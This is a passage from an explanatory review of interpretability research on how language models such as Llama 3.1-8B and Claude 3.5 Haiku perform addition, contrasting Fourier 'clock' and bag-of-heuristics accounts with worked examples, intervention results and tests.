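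In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for small networks that add modulo $n$. Their theorem assumes that each neuron in the first layer receives one wave from each operand and that both waves have the same frequency. With a ReLU, such a neuron fires only on what they call an approximate coset. A coset is the set of all numbers that leave the same remainder, such as 0, 6, 12 and so on, which all leave 0 when divided by 6. An approximate coset also includes numbers that are close to these on the neuron's circle.

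For example, with $n = 66$, a wave that completes 11 cycles has a period of exactly 6. A neuron whose activation follows this wave, with its peak at 0, fires strongly for multiples of 6 and half as strongly for numbers one above or below them. With $n = 67$, the period is no longer a whole number, so the activation varies among numbers with the same remainder. Among multiples of 6, it falls gradually as they get farther from 0. The pattern still resembles a remainder rule, but with uneven strengths.

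The theorem covers toy networks, but its main idea also applies to language models. It may help explain how a neuron detects its pattern, which the bag-of-heuristics account does not. For instance, one neuron in layer 17 of Llama 3-8B has the labels "first operand leaves 2 when divided by 5" and "second operand leaves 2 when divided by 5". A neuron that adds a wave of period 5 in one operand to a wave of period 5 in the other would produce this kind of striped pattern.

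### What the labels can hide

The procedure for labelling neurons makes waves look more like rules than they are. For rules about an operand, it uses only the ranking of operand pairs by a neuron's activation, not how much the activation differs between them. For example, if a neuron's activation is a pure wave of period 10 in the second operand, with its peak at 8, its highest-ranked pairs are exactly those in which the second operand ends in 8. The neuron therefore gets a perfect score of 1 for that rule, even though the wave at 67 and 69 still reaches 81% of its height at 68.

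For rules about the result, the procedure first multiplies the activation by the logit that the neuron's value vector gives the correct answer. This can even change the apparent period. Suppose that a gated neuron's activation and the logits from its value vector both follow the same wave of period 10, and that both swing equally far above and below zero. Where both are negative, their product is positive, because the neuron subtracts a vector that would have lowered the answer's logit. The product therefore peaks twice in every ten numbers:

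$$\cos^2\frac{2\pi n}{10} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{2\pi n}{5}\right)$$

The neuron would get a label for a remainder after division by 5, although it reads and writes a wave of period 10.

The published examples show some signs of smoothness. The layer 31 neuron labelled "result ends in 64" most strongly promotes ten number tokens, three ending in 64 and seven ending in 63. This is odd for a rule about two exact digits, but it would make sense if the neuron wrote a narrow peak on a circle of period 100, where 63 and 64 are neighbours. However, one neuron is weak evidence, and such a narrow peak would need more waves than the four in the helix.

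### Where the translation fails

Some rules do not fit Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula even after allowing for the nonlinear function. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is the clearest case. All four periods divide 100, so adding 100 to the first operand leaves every wave unchanged and shifts the linear part by a fixed amount. Consider three subtractions:

- 95 − 30 = 65
- 195 − 30 = 165
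- 295 − 30 = 265

For any choice of constants, the formula (with $a-b$ in place of $a+b$) puts the pre-activation for 165 exactly halfway between those for 65 and 265. So in a plain MLP, a neuron that follows the formula can't fire for 165 without also firing for 65 or 265.

A wave of period 200 would solve the problem, since it can peak at 165 and be at its lowest at 65 and 265. Gating could also solve it, because if one reading of the stream rises with the result and the other falls, their product can be largest in the middle. The formula may work well for GPT-J partly because sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 never exceed 198, which leaves no room for a third band. This suggests that the choice of operands, as well as the choice of model, affected which description looked right.

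Rules about remainders after division by 3, 7 or 13 are periodic, but their periods are not in the helix. Including these periods would be easy, but it would make the formula less informative about how the model adds. A neuron's label also does not guarantee that its effect on the output is a simple wave. The "divisible by 8" neuron should promote all multiples of 8 about equally, but eight of the ten numbers it promotes most are multiples of 48, including 96, 192, 384 and 768.

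Multi-result rules, which Nikankin and colleagues defined only for division, are even harder to describe with waves. If a neuron fires for results of 1, 2, 7 and 8, those results have no regular spacing, so describing the neuron would take many waves and explain little. The rule for identical operands depends on the difference between the operands, and the formula for addition has no term for that difference.

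The remaining 9% of important neurons have no label. Such a neuron might combine several waves so that no single rule stands out, in which case the Fourier description would fit it even though no label does. It might also be irregular under both descriptions. Nobody seems to have tested this by fitting waves to these neurons.

The Fourier account also leaves some neurons unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula fits neurons with large effects better than those with small ones. The repeating patterns that the neurons write to the logits are "complex and not well modeled by simple trigonometric functions". Sharp rules are one possible explanation, because they contain many short waves in addition to the main one.

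### Counting the votes for 36 + 47

If neurons can turn waves into rules, the last step of the two accounts may also be the same, because in both the model picks the number with the most combined support. In the Clock account, with the periods of the helix and equal weights, a candidate answer $c$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} \cos\frac{2\pi(c-s)}{T}$$

where $s$ is the true sum. For comparison, imagine a bag of four rules that each give one vote: the answer is odd, leaves 3 when divided by 5, ends in 3, and lies between 80 and 90. For 36 + 47 = 83, the results are:

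| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Wave total | Votes from four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 73 or 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 | 3 |
| 63 or 103 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 | 3 |
| 82 or 84 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1 |
| 88 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 2 |
| 183 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

This worked example quantifies the tendency to be wrong by exactly 10, though its numbers were not measured in any model. The waves score 83 higher than 82 and 84 by 2.88, but higher than 73 and 93 by only 0.19. Every number that ends in 3 scores at least 2, and no other number scores more than 1.5. Moderate noise would therefore change the tens digit but not the last digit, as happens in most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers. Under the four rules, if 183 is excluded, 73 and 93 also tie for second place with other numbers that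 end in 3.

The small lead over 73 and 93 comes entirely from the wave of period 100. Doubling that wave's weight would double the lead to 0.38. GPT-J may also give longer periods more weight, since the circles in its operands' helix tend to be larger for longer periods, but the weights that matter here are those in the final logits.

McCracken and colleagues analysed the same kind of score for addition modulo $n$, but with $m$ frequencies chosen at random. They proved that, with probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer leads every other answer by more than $\delta m$ as long as

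$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For $n = 113$, seven random frequencies therefore give at least an even chance of a lead greater than a quarter of the maximum score. With the helix's four periods, the lead over 73 and 93 is only about a twentieth of the maximum. Periods that match the decimal system separate numbers with different last digits very well, but are worse at separating numbers that differ only in the tens digit.

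The waves also leave 83 tied with 183. Adding a wave of period 200 would raise the total for 83 to 5 and lower the total for 183 to 3. A range rule can also break the tie. In the example, 183 loses a vote under the rule "between 80 and 90". Kantamneni and Tegmark give a related reason for including a line in the helix. They say that with circles alone, it is unclear how a model could tell which of two numbers is greater.

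Feucht and colleagues observed something very like this tie in Llama 3.1-8B. When the model works out which month comes six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14. The team copied the part of the activation that holds this number into an ordinary addition prompt. This raised the probability of both 14 and 114, and in some of these experiments the number that was 100 too large was the more likely of the two. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it reasons about months, because the sums are always small. If so, the copied activation would specify a position on the shorter circles but not the hundreds.

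### A test that could decide

To compare the descriptions fairly, researchers would need to apply both to the same neurons in the same model, with the same prompts. They would need to choose the neurons by their effect on the answer, regardless of how well either description fits, and measure the same quantities for both, ideally each neuron's pre-activation and activation.

The researchers would first have to turn the rules into numerical predictions, which they could do by predicting, for each label, one activation for pairs that satisfy the rule and another for pairs that do not. They would also need to account for how flexible each description is, since the formula has 27 constants per neuron and the rules come from a long list of candidates, with 249 for remainders alone. Testing on held-out sums would reveal overfitting, especially if the researchers held out every sum with a particular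 operand, such as 47.

They could then put the predictions from each description into the model, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did for waves only, and compare the model's accuracy in each case. Small networks show why accuracy alone might not be enough. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with 256 hidden neurons and a ReLU to add modulo 97. For most neurons, the input weights followed square waves rather than cosines. A square wave switches between a high and a low value, like an on-off rule.

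Swaroop then replaced all the weights with ideal waves, keeping only each neuron's frequency and phases (the positions of its peaks). The original networks got 99.98% of unseen sums right. They got 99.96% with cosines throughout, and 99.92% with square waves for the input weights and cosines for the output weights. The shape made almost no difference to accuracy, even though square waves matched the real input weights more closely. This is understandable, since a single cosine captures 81% of the variation in an ideal square wave.

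Swaroop's other networks learned from data in which 30% of the answers were wrong, and they got only 0.40% of unseen sums right. After the replacement with square input waves and cosine output waves, they got 95.8% right. An idealised description can therefore perform far better than the network it describes, because it removes noise that prevents the network from working. High accuracy after a replacement shows that the description contains enough information for the task, but not that the network computes the answer that way.

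A better test would use cases where the descriptions predict different behaviour. A neuron labelled "second operand ends in 8" should activate more for 67 than for 63 if it follows a wave, but about equally for both if it follows an on-off rule. The predictions also differ for larger numbers. A neuron that follows waves of period 100 or less should repeat its pattern in the next hundred, while a range neuron should stay inactive. Researchers could also replace a neuron's activation with the value each description predicts for a different sum, then check which value has an effect closer to that of the neuron's real activation for that sum.

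No published study seems to have run this comparison on a language model. Naganna and colleagues applied the labels to Llama neurons in several prompt formats but did not fit waves to the same neurons. Baeumel and colleagues connected the rules with digit positions rather than waves, and did so only by inspecting plots. Feucht and colleagues came closest by comparing when neurons fire with the circles they write to, but they did not test the waves against a set of rules.

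## Two networks in which both patterns have been found

Models such as Llama 3.1-8B represent the months of the year on a circle. Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama works out which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 rather than moving around that circle. It does the addition with a small group of neurons that respond to simple patterns in the operands and write to circles for ordinary numbers. Anthropic researchers found a similar mixture of rough and exact rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The evidence from Llama is more direct because Feucht and colleagues studied the model's own neurons, whereas the Anthropic team studied a substitute network trained to imitate Haiku.

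### Six months after August

The team tested Llama on questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and on plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. The calendar and clock questions went up to two full cycles ahead, which is 24 months for the questions about months.

The model's mistakes already suggested that it was not moving around a circle. It answered every question about months correctly when the answer fell in the same year, such as three months after June, but got only 55% right when the count passed December. On a circle, the step from December to January is the same as any other.

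Results from linear probes also supported this. The probes detected the circle of months at the month token's position, but could not detect it reliably at the last position until layers 22 to 25, although the information about the answer is already at that position after layer 18.

Llama instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does badly when asked directly for remainders, as in "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", so the conversion probably does not rely on a general method for finding them. The researchers focused on the addition and left the conversion for future work.

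### Finding the directions that carry a number

To locate the addition, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which the discussion of the Clock algorithm introduced. Suppose the quantity to swap is the starting month. The model processes "two months after April" and, in a separate run, "six months after October". If $h_o$ and $h_c$ are the vectors at the same layer and position in the two runs, the researcher replaces $h_o$ with

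$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

The columns of $R$ are a few perpendicular unit vectors. The formula swaps the part of the vector that lies along these directions and leaves the rest unchanged. If the directions encode only the starting month, the model should now answer "December", which is two months after October. DAS trains $R$ on thousands of such pairs to maximize the probability of the expected answer, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

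The team trained $R$ on 3,584 pairs and tested it on 512 others, using only questions that Llama normally answers correctly. They allowed up to eight directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and plain sums, out of the 4,096 dimensions of the stream. At layer 18, the swap produced the expected answer in these shares of the test pairs:

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Number added, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
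|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower just after this MLP, so the addition seems to happen there.

DAS chooses directions for their effect on the output, so it could find some that push the model towards an answer but don't normally carry the quantity. But the team trained the directions separately for each task, and the change from operands to answer came at the same MLP every time. The evidence is weaker for plain sums, where swapping one operand worked in fewer than two thirds of cases.

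### Copying a sum from one task to another

If all four tasks share one addition step, a sum computed in one task should be usable in another. The team tested this by copying activations between tasks along both tasks' answer directions.

Copying activations from "6+8=" into a question about months should make Llama answer "February", the 14th month counting from January, whatever the question was. At layer 18, the copied sum produced the predicted month about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly on its own. The success rate was at least 40% for weekdays and hours too.

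Copying activations in the other direction, from a question about months into a plain addition prompt, reveals the sum that Llama computed before naming a month. Two questions whose answer is March may have different sums, 3 and 15, and their activations produced different numbers in the addition prompt. More than 60% of these interventions gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none made the model more likely to name a month. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but the copied activation often yields 30, the correct sum. Across the questions about months that Llama answered incorrectly, the right sum appeared in 63% of the interventions, so many of these errors must arise when the model converts the sum to a month.

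The extra 100 is the near-tie between 14 and 114 described earlier, which the researchers call an echo. It also appeared when they copied from weekdays and hours. Circles explain the echo well, but a bag of heuristics could also produce it if it had rules for the last two digits and none for the hundreds digit.

With Monday counted as 1 and Tuesday as 2, the numbers that came out of the weekday questions were consistently 4 too high, so a sum of 6 appeared as 10. In a later experiment, the results were most consistent when Feucht and colleagues counted Saturday as 0. They have no good explanation for either numbering and do not claim to understand how Llama counts weekdays.

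### Moving the answer around its circles

DAS finds useful directions but doesn't show what shape the numbers form along them. To look for circles, the team trained linear probes on plain sums. For each period $T$ from 1 to 150, one probe predicted the cosine of the sum's angle and another predicted the sine. The sum was easiest to read at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The signal at longer periods was strong but spread over many neighbouring values, and the team picked 50 and 100, partly because they suit a decimal system.

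Although the probes were trained only on plain sums, they also revealed circles with these periods in the activations for months, weekdays and hours. Goodfire's summary describes the addition as a separate small problem on each circle, much like the earlier example of 36 + 47.

The researchers then tried to change the answer by moving it around the circles. For "four months after March", the sum is 7. If they moved it to 6, the model should answer "June" instead of "July". On each circle, they measured the current distance $r$ from the centre and replaced the two coordinates with

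$$\alpha r\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

where $n'$ is the new sum and $\alpha$ is a factor that enlarges the circle. Averaged over all the prompts in a task, most of the probability moved to the intended answer. Probes trained on sums could thus control answers about months, which is good evidence that the two tasks share a number format. It would be hard to explain if the probes had merely picked up some peculiarity of addition prompts.

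The results for single prompts were much noisier. The method worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". It also needed $\alpha = 10$ (see the discussion of the Clock algorithm), so it does not show that the circles alone determine the answer at their normal size.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Next, the team looked for the neurons that write the answer. They took each neuron's down vector $d$ and measured how much of its length lies within the answer directions found by DAS:

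$$\omega(d) = \frac{\lVert R^\top d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

Most neurons in layer 18 have a low score. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, which left 28 neurons for plain sums, about 0.2% of the layer. At the same threshold, 26 neurons remained for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28.

This selection depends only on where a neuron writes, so the match mentioned earlier between a neuron's firing period and the circle it writes to is a separate finding. A neuron of period 10, for example, responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. The neurons that Llama uses for sums but not for months or weekdays all have long periods, as one would expect because the month and weekday tasks have small sums.

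The team tested the group in three ways: by setting every other neuron in this MLP to zero, by setting the 28 to zero, and by reversing the sign of their activations. They left all the other layers intact. For questions that looked no more than one cycle ahead, and for plain sums, accuracy was as follows:

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
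| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |

Reversing the signs moves each neuron's contribution to the opposite side of its circle. This did more damage than removing the neurons, so the model evidently uses the direction of their contributions.

With only the 28 neurons active, most of the new errors on plain sums came from pairs of large operands. The researchers suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. Even without the 28 neurons, Llama kept half of its accuracy on hours, so other neurons or layers must also contribute to the answer.

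The finding that 28 neurons are nearly enough is compatible with that of Nikankin and colleagues, who needed about 200 in each of the later layers of Llama 3-8B. Feucht's team ablated the other neurons in only one MLP, so later layers could still use hundreds of neurons to turn the sum into logits.

Some of the 28 neurons would fit easily into a bag of heuristics. One has a gate reading that is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and an up reading that is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. It therefore responds strongly to "six hours after 15:00". Nikankin and colleagues' method could give such a neuron two labels, one for each operand. These labels would describe when the neuron fires, but its contribution is a vector that it writes to the circle of period 5, where it combines with the vectors of the other neurons in its group.

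### How multiplication can add two angles

A gated neuron multiplies two readings of the stream, which makes this combination easier to understand. Let $x = 2\pi a/T$ and $y = 2\pi b/T$ be the angles of the operands on a circle of period $T$. Suppose that the gate reads a wave in $a$, that the up vector reads a wave in $b$, and that the nonlinear function leaves the gate's reading unchanged. The neuron's activation is then

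$$\cos(x+\phi)\cos(y+\psi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(x+y+\phi+\psi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(x-y+\phi-\psi)$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ shift the positions of the peaks. The first term is a wave in $a+b$, which is what addition requires. The second is a wave in $a-b$, which is a nuisance, because it makes the neuron respond differently to 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 even though both make 14.

Several neurons together can cancel the unwanted second term. For example, three neurons might each shift both waves by the same amount, 0° in the first, 60° in the second and 120° in the third. Since $\phi = \psi$ in each neuron, the unwanted term is always $\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(x-y)$. If the neurons' down vectors are equally long and point in three directions 120° apart, their contributions of this term add up to zero. The wanted term differs from neuron to neuron, so it does not cancel.

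For 6 + 8 on the circle of period 10, the operands are at 216° and 288°, and the neurons contribute:

| Shift of both waves | Direction of the down vector | Activation | Contribution to the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | −0.25 | (−0.25, 0.00) |
| 60° | 240° | 0.10 | (−0.05, −0.09) |
| 120° | 120° | 0.61 | (−0.31, 0.53) |
| Total | | | (−0.61, 0.44) |

The total points to 144°, the position of numbers that end in 4. For 5 + 9, the three activations are different (−0.81, −0.46 and 0.05), but the total is exactly the same. The information that the sum ends in 4 exists only in the neurons' combined output, since none of the three responds to that property.

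Llama's neurons work together in a similar way, as in the earlier example of four hours after 18:00. When the starting hour changes, the combined vector of the six neurons with period 5 turns to roughly the right angle. Feucht and colleagues did not fit the product formula to the neurons, so the derivation shows how a gated MLP could add angles, but not that Llama's neurons have exactly these shifts and directions.

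### Where the real neurons differ

Llama's nonlinear function does not leave the gate's reading unchanged. It can be split into two parts:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z}{2}\tanh\frac{z}{2}$$

The first part is half the original reading, so it gives the product above at half strength. The second part has the same value for $z$ and $-z$, and it adds other waves, including one in $b$ alone. A second neuron with the opposite gate vector and the opposite down vector would cancel these extra waves exactly, because $\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z) = z$. Llama's neurons may not come in such pairs, but pairs may be unnecessary if the extra waves are small or other neurons cancel them.

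The approximation is best when the neuron is strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that gated neurons in general behave approximately like products at high activations. This supports the derivation where a neuron contributes most.

The gate and up vectors also divide the work less neatly than in the formula. Only 17 of the 28 neurons keep the operands apart on questions about hours, and none do on plain sums. Feucht's team calls neurons that keep them apart "split" and the others "mixed". The criterion for "split" is fairly loose, since a vector only has to overlap one operand's directions at least 1.5 times as much as the other's.

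A mixed neuron can still produce the necessary product. If both vectors read $\cos x + \cos y$, the neuron computes

$$(\cos x + \cos y)^2 = \cos^2 x + \cos^2 y + 2\cos x\cos y$$

which contains $\cos x\cos y$ along with two terms that depend on a single operand. Other neurons would have to cancel those. Alternatively, earlier layers may already have done part of the addition, which would fit the low success rate for swapping single operands in plain sums.

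The two neurons of period 2 differ from the ideal in another way. A single product neuron could distinguish all even sums from all odd ones, because $a+b$ and $a-b$ are always both even or both odd, which makes the unwanted wave identical to the wanted one. Llama instead uses two neurons, one that responds to an even number plus an odd number and one that fires only when both numbers are even. Their down vectors point in almost the same direction within the answer subspace, but the second neuron's activation is always negative, so it pushes the output in the opposite direction. This looks more like a pair of rules about odd and even operands than a single wave.

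### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) started from individual units rather than circles to trace how Haiku completes "36+59=" with "95". A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a cross-layer transcoder and analysed its features instead of Haiku's neurons. The transcoder is a network that imitates the outputs of Haiku's MLPs using 30 million features. A feature works like a neuron, but the transcoder is trained so that only a few features are active at a time, which often makes them easier to interpret.

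The researchers used this replacement to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and how strongly each one contributes to the next. They also plotted every feature's activity at the "=" token for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, much as Nikankin and colleagues did for neurons. The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths:

- On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and then to one for "the sum is near 92".
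- On the exact path, features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and then to one for "the sum ends in 5".

The only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer. The model never has to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the rough path estimates the whole sum.

The team calls the features in the middle of each path lookup-table features, because they match a pair of inputs to a result, like an entry in a memorised addition table. This step helps because a single transcoder feature cannot fire for every pair of last digits whose sum ends in 5 without also firing for other pairs. A transcoder feature adds up contributions from its inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. If one feature fired for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, the contributions of these four digits would add up to more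 than twice the threshold. At least one of the pairs 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 would then exceed the threshold too, and the feature would fire for a sum that ends in 4 or 6. A feature for the single pair 6 + 9 avoids this problem, and a later feature can collect all the pairs whose sum ends in 5.

The replacement network has this limit regardless of how Haiku's own neurons work. A gated neuron can avoid the limit by multiplying, as the example of odd and even sums showed. Some of the lookup-table features may therefore reflect the replacement network as well as Haiku. But Llama's neuron for adding a multiple of 5 to a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 resembles a coarse entry in the same sort of table, and that neuron is part of the model itself.

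### Testing the lookup table

A graph of the replacement network is a hypothesis about Haiku, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the real model. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active, unexpectedly, in academic citations, and they tested it on one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998.

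The last digit changed as expected from the lookup table, and the rest of the year stayed the same. The experiment also shows that the feature does more than recognise the format of an arithmetic question. The feature was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and business costs, at points where an addition meant the next number should end in 5.

Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In a line of code containing "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 raise the score of the answer 9, but they also activate features that lead to 27 when the context shows that a multiplication follows. Llama similarly converts 14 to February instead of writing the number.

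### What Haiku said about its method

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, saying that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for this longer prompt contained the same kinds of features as before, with a rough path and an exact path.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process, so its explanation need not match its mechanism. A model's description of its method, whether carrying or rotation, is therefore weak evidence about how it adds in a single pass. Haiku may still be able to carry, because a model that writes out the steps of a column addition may follow a different procedure from one that answers at once.

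### Rough and exact, long and short

Haiku's two paths closely resemble what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL, where long waves approximate the sum and short waves determine its remainders. But some of this similarity follows from mathematics alone, because rules and waves can be translated into each other, as shown earlier. Lindsey and colleagues did not measure whether Haiku's addition features write to circles, or whether they fire according to smooth waves or sharp rules. Their work is therefore good evidence that rough and exact rules operate in parallel, but only indirect evidence for the Fourier account.

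The team gained satisfying insight from its graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and it chose successful cases to publish. The replacement network also reproduces Haiku imperfectly, and the graphs represent what it misses as error terms that nobody can interpret. The experiment with *Polymer* therefore matters more than the graph, because it changed the output of Haiku itself.

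### The same features as single neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for Haiku's addition features among the neurons of Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, the chat version of the model. They asked the model to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to each answer.

They then tested how well a neuron's contribution identifies a property of the sum. For example, a neuron's score for sums that end in 1 is the probability that its contribution is larger for a randomly chosen sum that ends in 1 than for a randomly chosen sum that doesn't. A score of 0.5 means no relationship, 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means perfect separation in the opposite direction. For every last digit, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. The best one, in layer 21, scored 0.999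 for sums that end in 1.

The neurons for tens digits were less precise, and the researchers think they may approximate the whole sum instead. If so, they would correspond to Haiku's rough path. The Llama neurons therefore show the same mixture of rough and exact responses, observed directly rather than through a replacement network.

The researchers also searched for neurons that respond to remainders after division by 2 through 9. They found one clear neuron for 2, which promotes odd sums, and one for 5. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, every neuron scored close to chance. These results fit the periods in the Fourier account better than the longer list of remainder rules that Nikankin and colleagues reported for Llama 3-8B. The comparison is inexact because the earlier team used larger operands and scored neurons differently.

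The published scores also give limited evidence about the shape of the responses. One neuron in layer 19 scored above 0.85 for both sums ending in 0 and sums ending in 1. Another in the same layer did so for 8 and 9, and one in layer 20 did so for 6 and 7. A wave of period 10 that peaks between two digits would produce this pattern, but so would a rule that covers both digits. By contrast, a neuron in layer 28 scored 0.998 for sums ending in 2 and contributed almost nothing to the others. Smooth responses may become sharper in later layers, but a handful of neurons is too few to establish this.

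### From neurons back to features

Shabalin and Piotrowski connected the two kinds of evidence by asking whether transcoder features are often copies of single neurons. They examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In most of them, roughly half of the active features in the later layers closely matched a single neuron in both what they read and what they write.

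In one case study, they returned to layer 18 of Llama 3.1-8B and the 28 addition neurons. They examined three transcoders for this layer and selected the features that write to the answer directions found by DAS. The features covered the same periods as the neurons, and most of them pointed in nearly the same direction as one of the 28 neurons.

In one of these transcoders, 87 features passed the test. Subtracting their contributions from the MLP's output reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, close to the effect of zeroing the neurons. Sixty-three of these features closely matched single neurons, and removing only those reduced accuracy to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy much more than removing the 63 alone, which is hard to reconcile with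 that explanation and suggests that the 24 matter once the others are gone.

This makes it more plausible that Haiku's addition features correspond to something in its neurons, but does not prove it. Haiku's transcoder spans many layers, while these transcoders each imitate one layer, and how closely features match neurons varies a good deal from one transcoder to another.

The detailed evidence about neurons that write to circles during addition comes from Llama 3.1-8B, and Feucht and colleagues caution against assuming that other models work the same way. The weaker results for Gemma 4 12B give some support to that caution. Gemma 3 4B, an older Google model, shows a partial parallel on a counting task. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave it text broken into lines of fixed width and averaged its activations at each distance from the start of a line. In the middle layers, these averages form a smooth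 spiral. Individual neurons fire most strongly over a particular stretch of the line, as a neuron following a range rule would, and seven of the eight clearest position features in layer 20 matched such a neuron.

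## Multiplication, other operations and longer numbers

Most of the evidence for rotation comes from models adding two short numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark claim the Clock algorithm only for addition, though they also tested the helix on subtraction, division and multiplication by a constant. Nikankin and colleagues claim the bag of heuristics for all four basic operations, because they found labelled neurons for each. The two accounts may therefore differ in scope even where they agree about short sums.

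### Why rotation does not multiply

Adding the angles of two numbers on a circle gives the position of their sum, and subtracting them gives the position of their difference, but no equally simple step gives the position of their product. A model would have to turn through the angle of 37 twenty-four times to find 37 × 24 on the circle of period 100. If $x$ is the angle of 37, $\cos(24x)$ is a polynomial of degree 24 in $\cos x$, and the degree changes with the second operand. A single MLP layer that can combine two angles is therefore far from able to multiply this way.

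Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since $\log(ab) = \log a + \log b$, so a slide rule can multiply by adding two lengths. But telling 888 from 889 by their logarithms requires a precision of about one part in a thousand, and GPT-J's ordinary number line is already too imprecise for addition.

Multiplication modulo a prime number has an exact counterpart, the discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every remainder except zero:

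| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of the power of 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 4 is 3^4 and 5 is 3^5, so their product is 3^9. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3^9 equals 3^3, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Because the exponents repeat, they lie on a circle, and a network can add them by rotation.

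A small network does seem to learn this. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, with the settings Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. The network saw 30% of the pairs and learned to answer all the others correctly. With the numbers in their usual order, its embeddings used all frequencies about equally, as *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) had already reported for multiplication. When Nguyen reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, four frequencies stood out. In this order, 496 of the 512 MLP neurons had more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

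Nguyen inferred the algorithm from these patterns but did not remove the four frequencies to see whether the network still worked. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can easily miss a periodic structure when they sort numbers by size.

Ordinary multiplication does not wrap around at a prime, so discrete logarithms cannot give the whole product, but they could help find its last digit. For 37 × 24, we can work modulo 5, where the powers of 2 with exponents 0 to 3 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Since 37 leaves a remainder of 2 and 24 leaves a remainder of 4, their exponents are 1 and 2. These add up to 3, so the product leaves a remainder of 3. The product is also even because 24 is even, and 8 is the only even digit that leaves a remainder of 3. But a table of all pairs of last digits has only 100 entries, so a language model may not need this method.

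### What a last digit and a rough size leave open

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining the sum's last digit with a rough estimate of the sum. The same method would partly work for 37 × 24. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and 7 × 4 = 28, so the answer ends in 8. A gated neuron could roughly estimate the product by multiplying estimates of the two factors' sizes.

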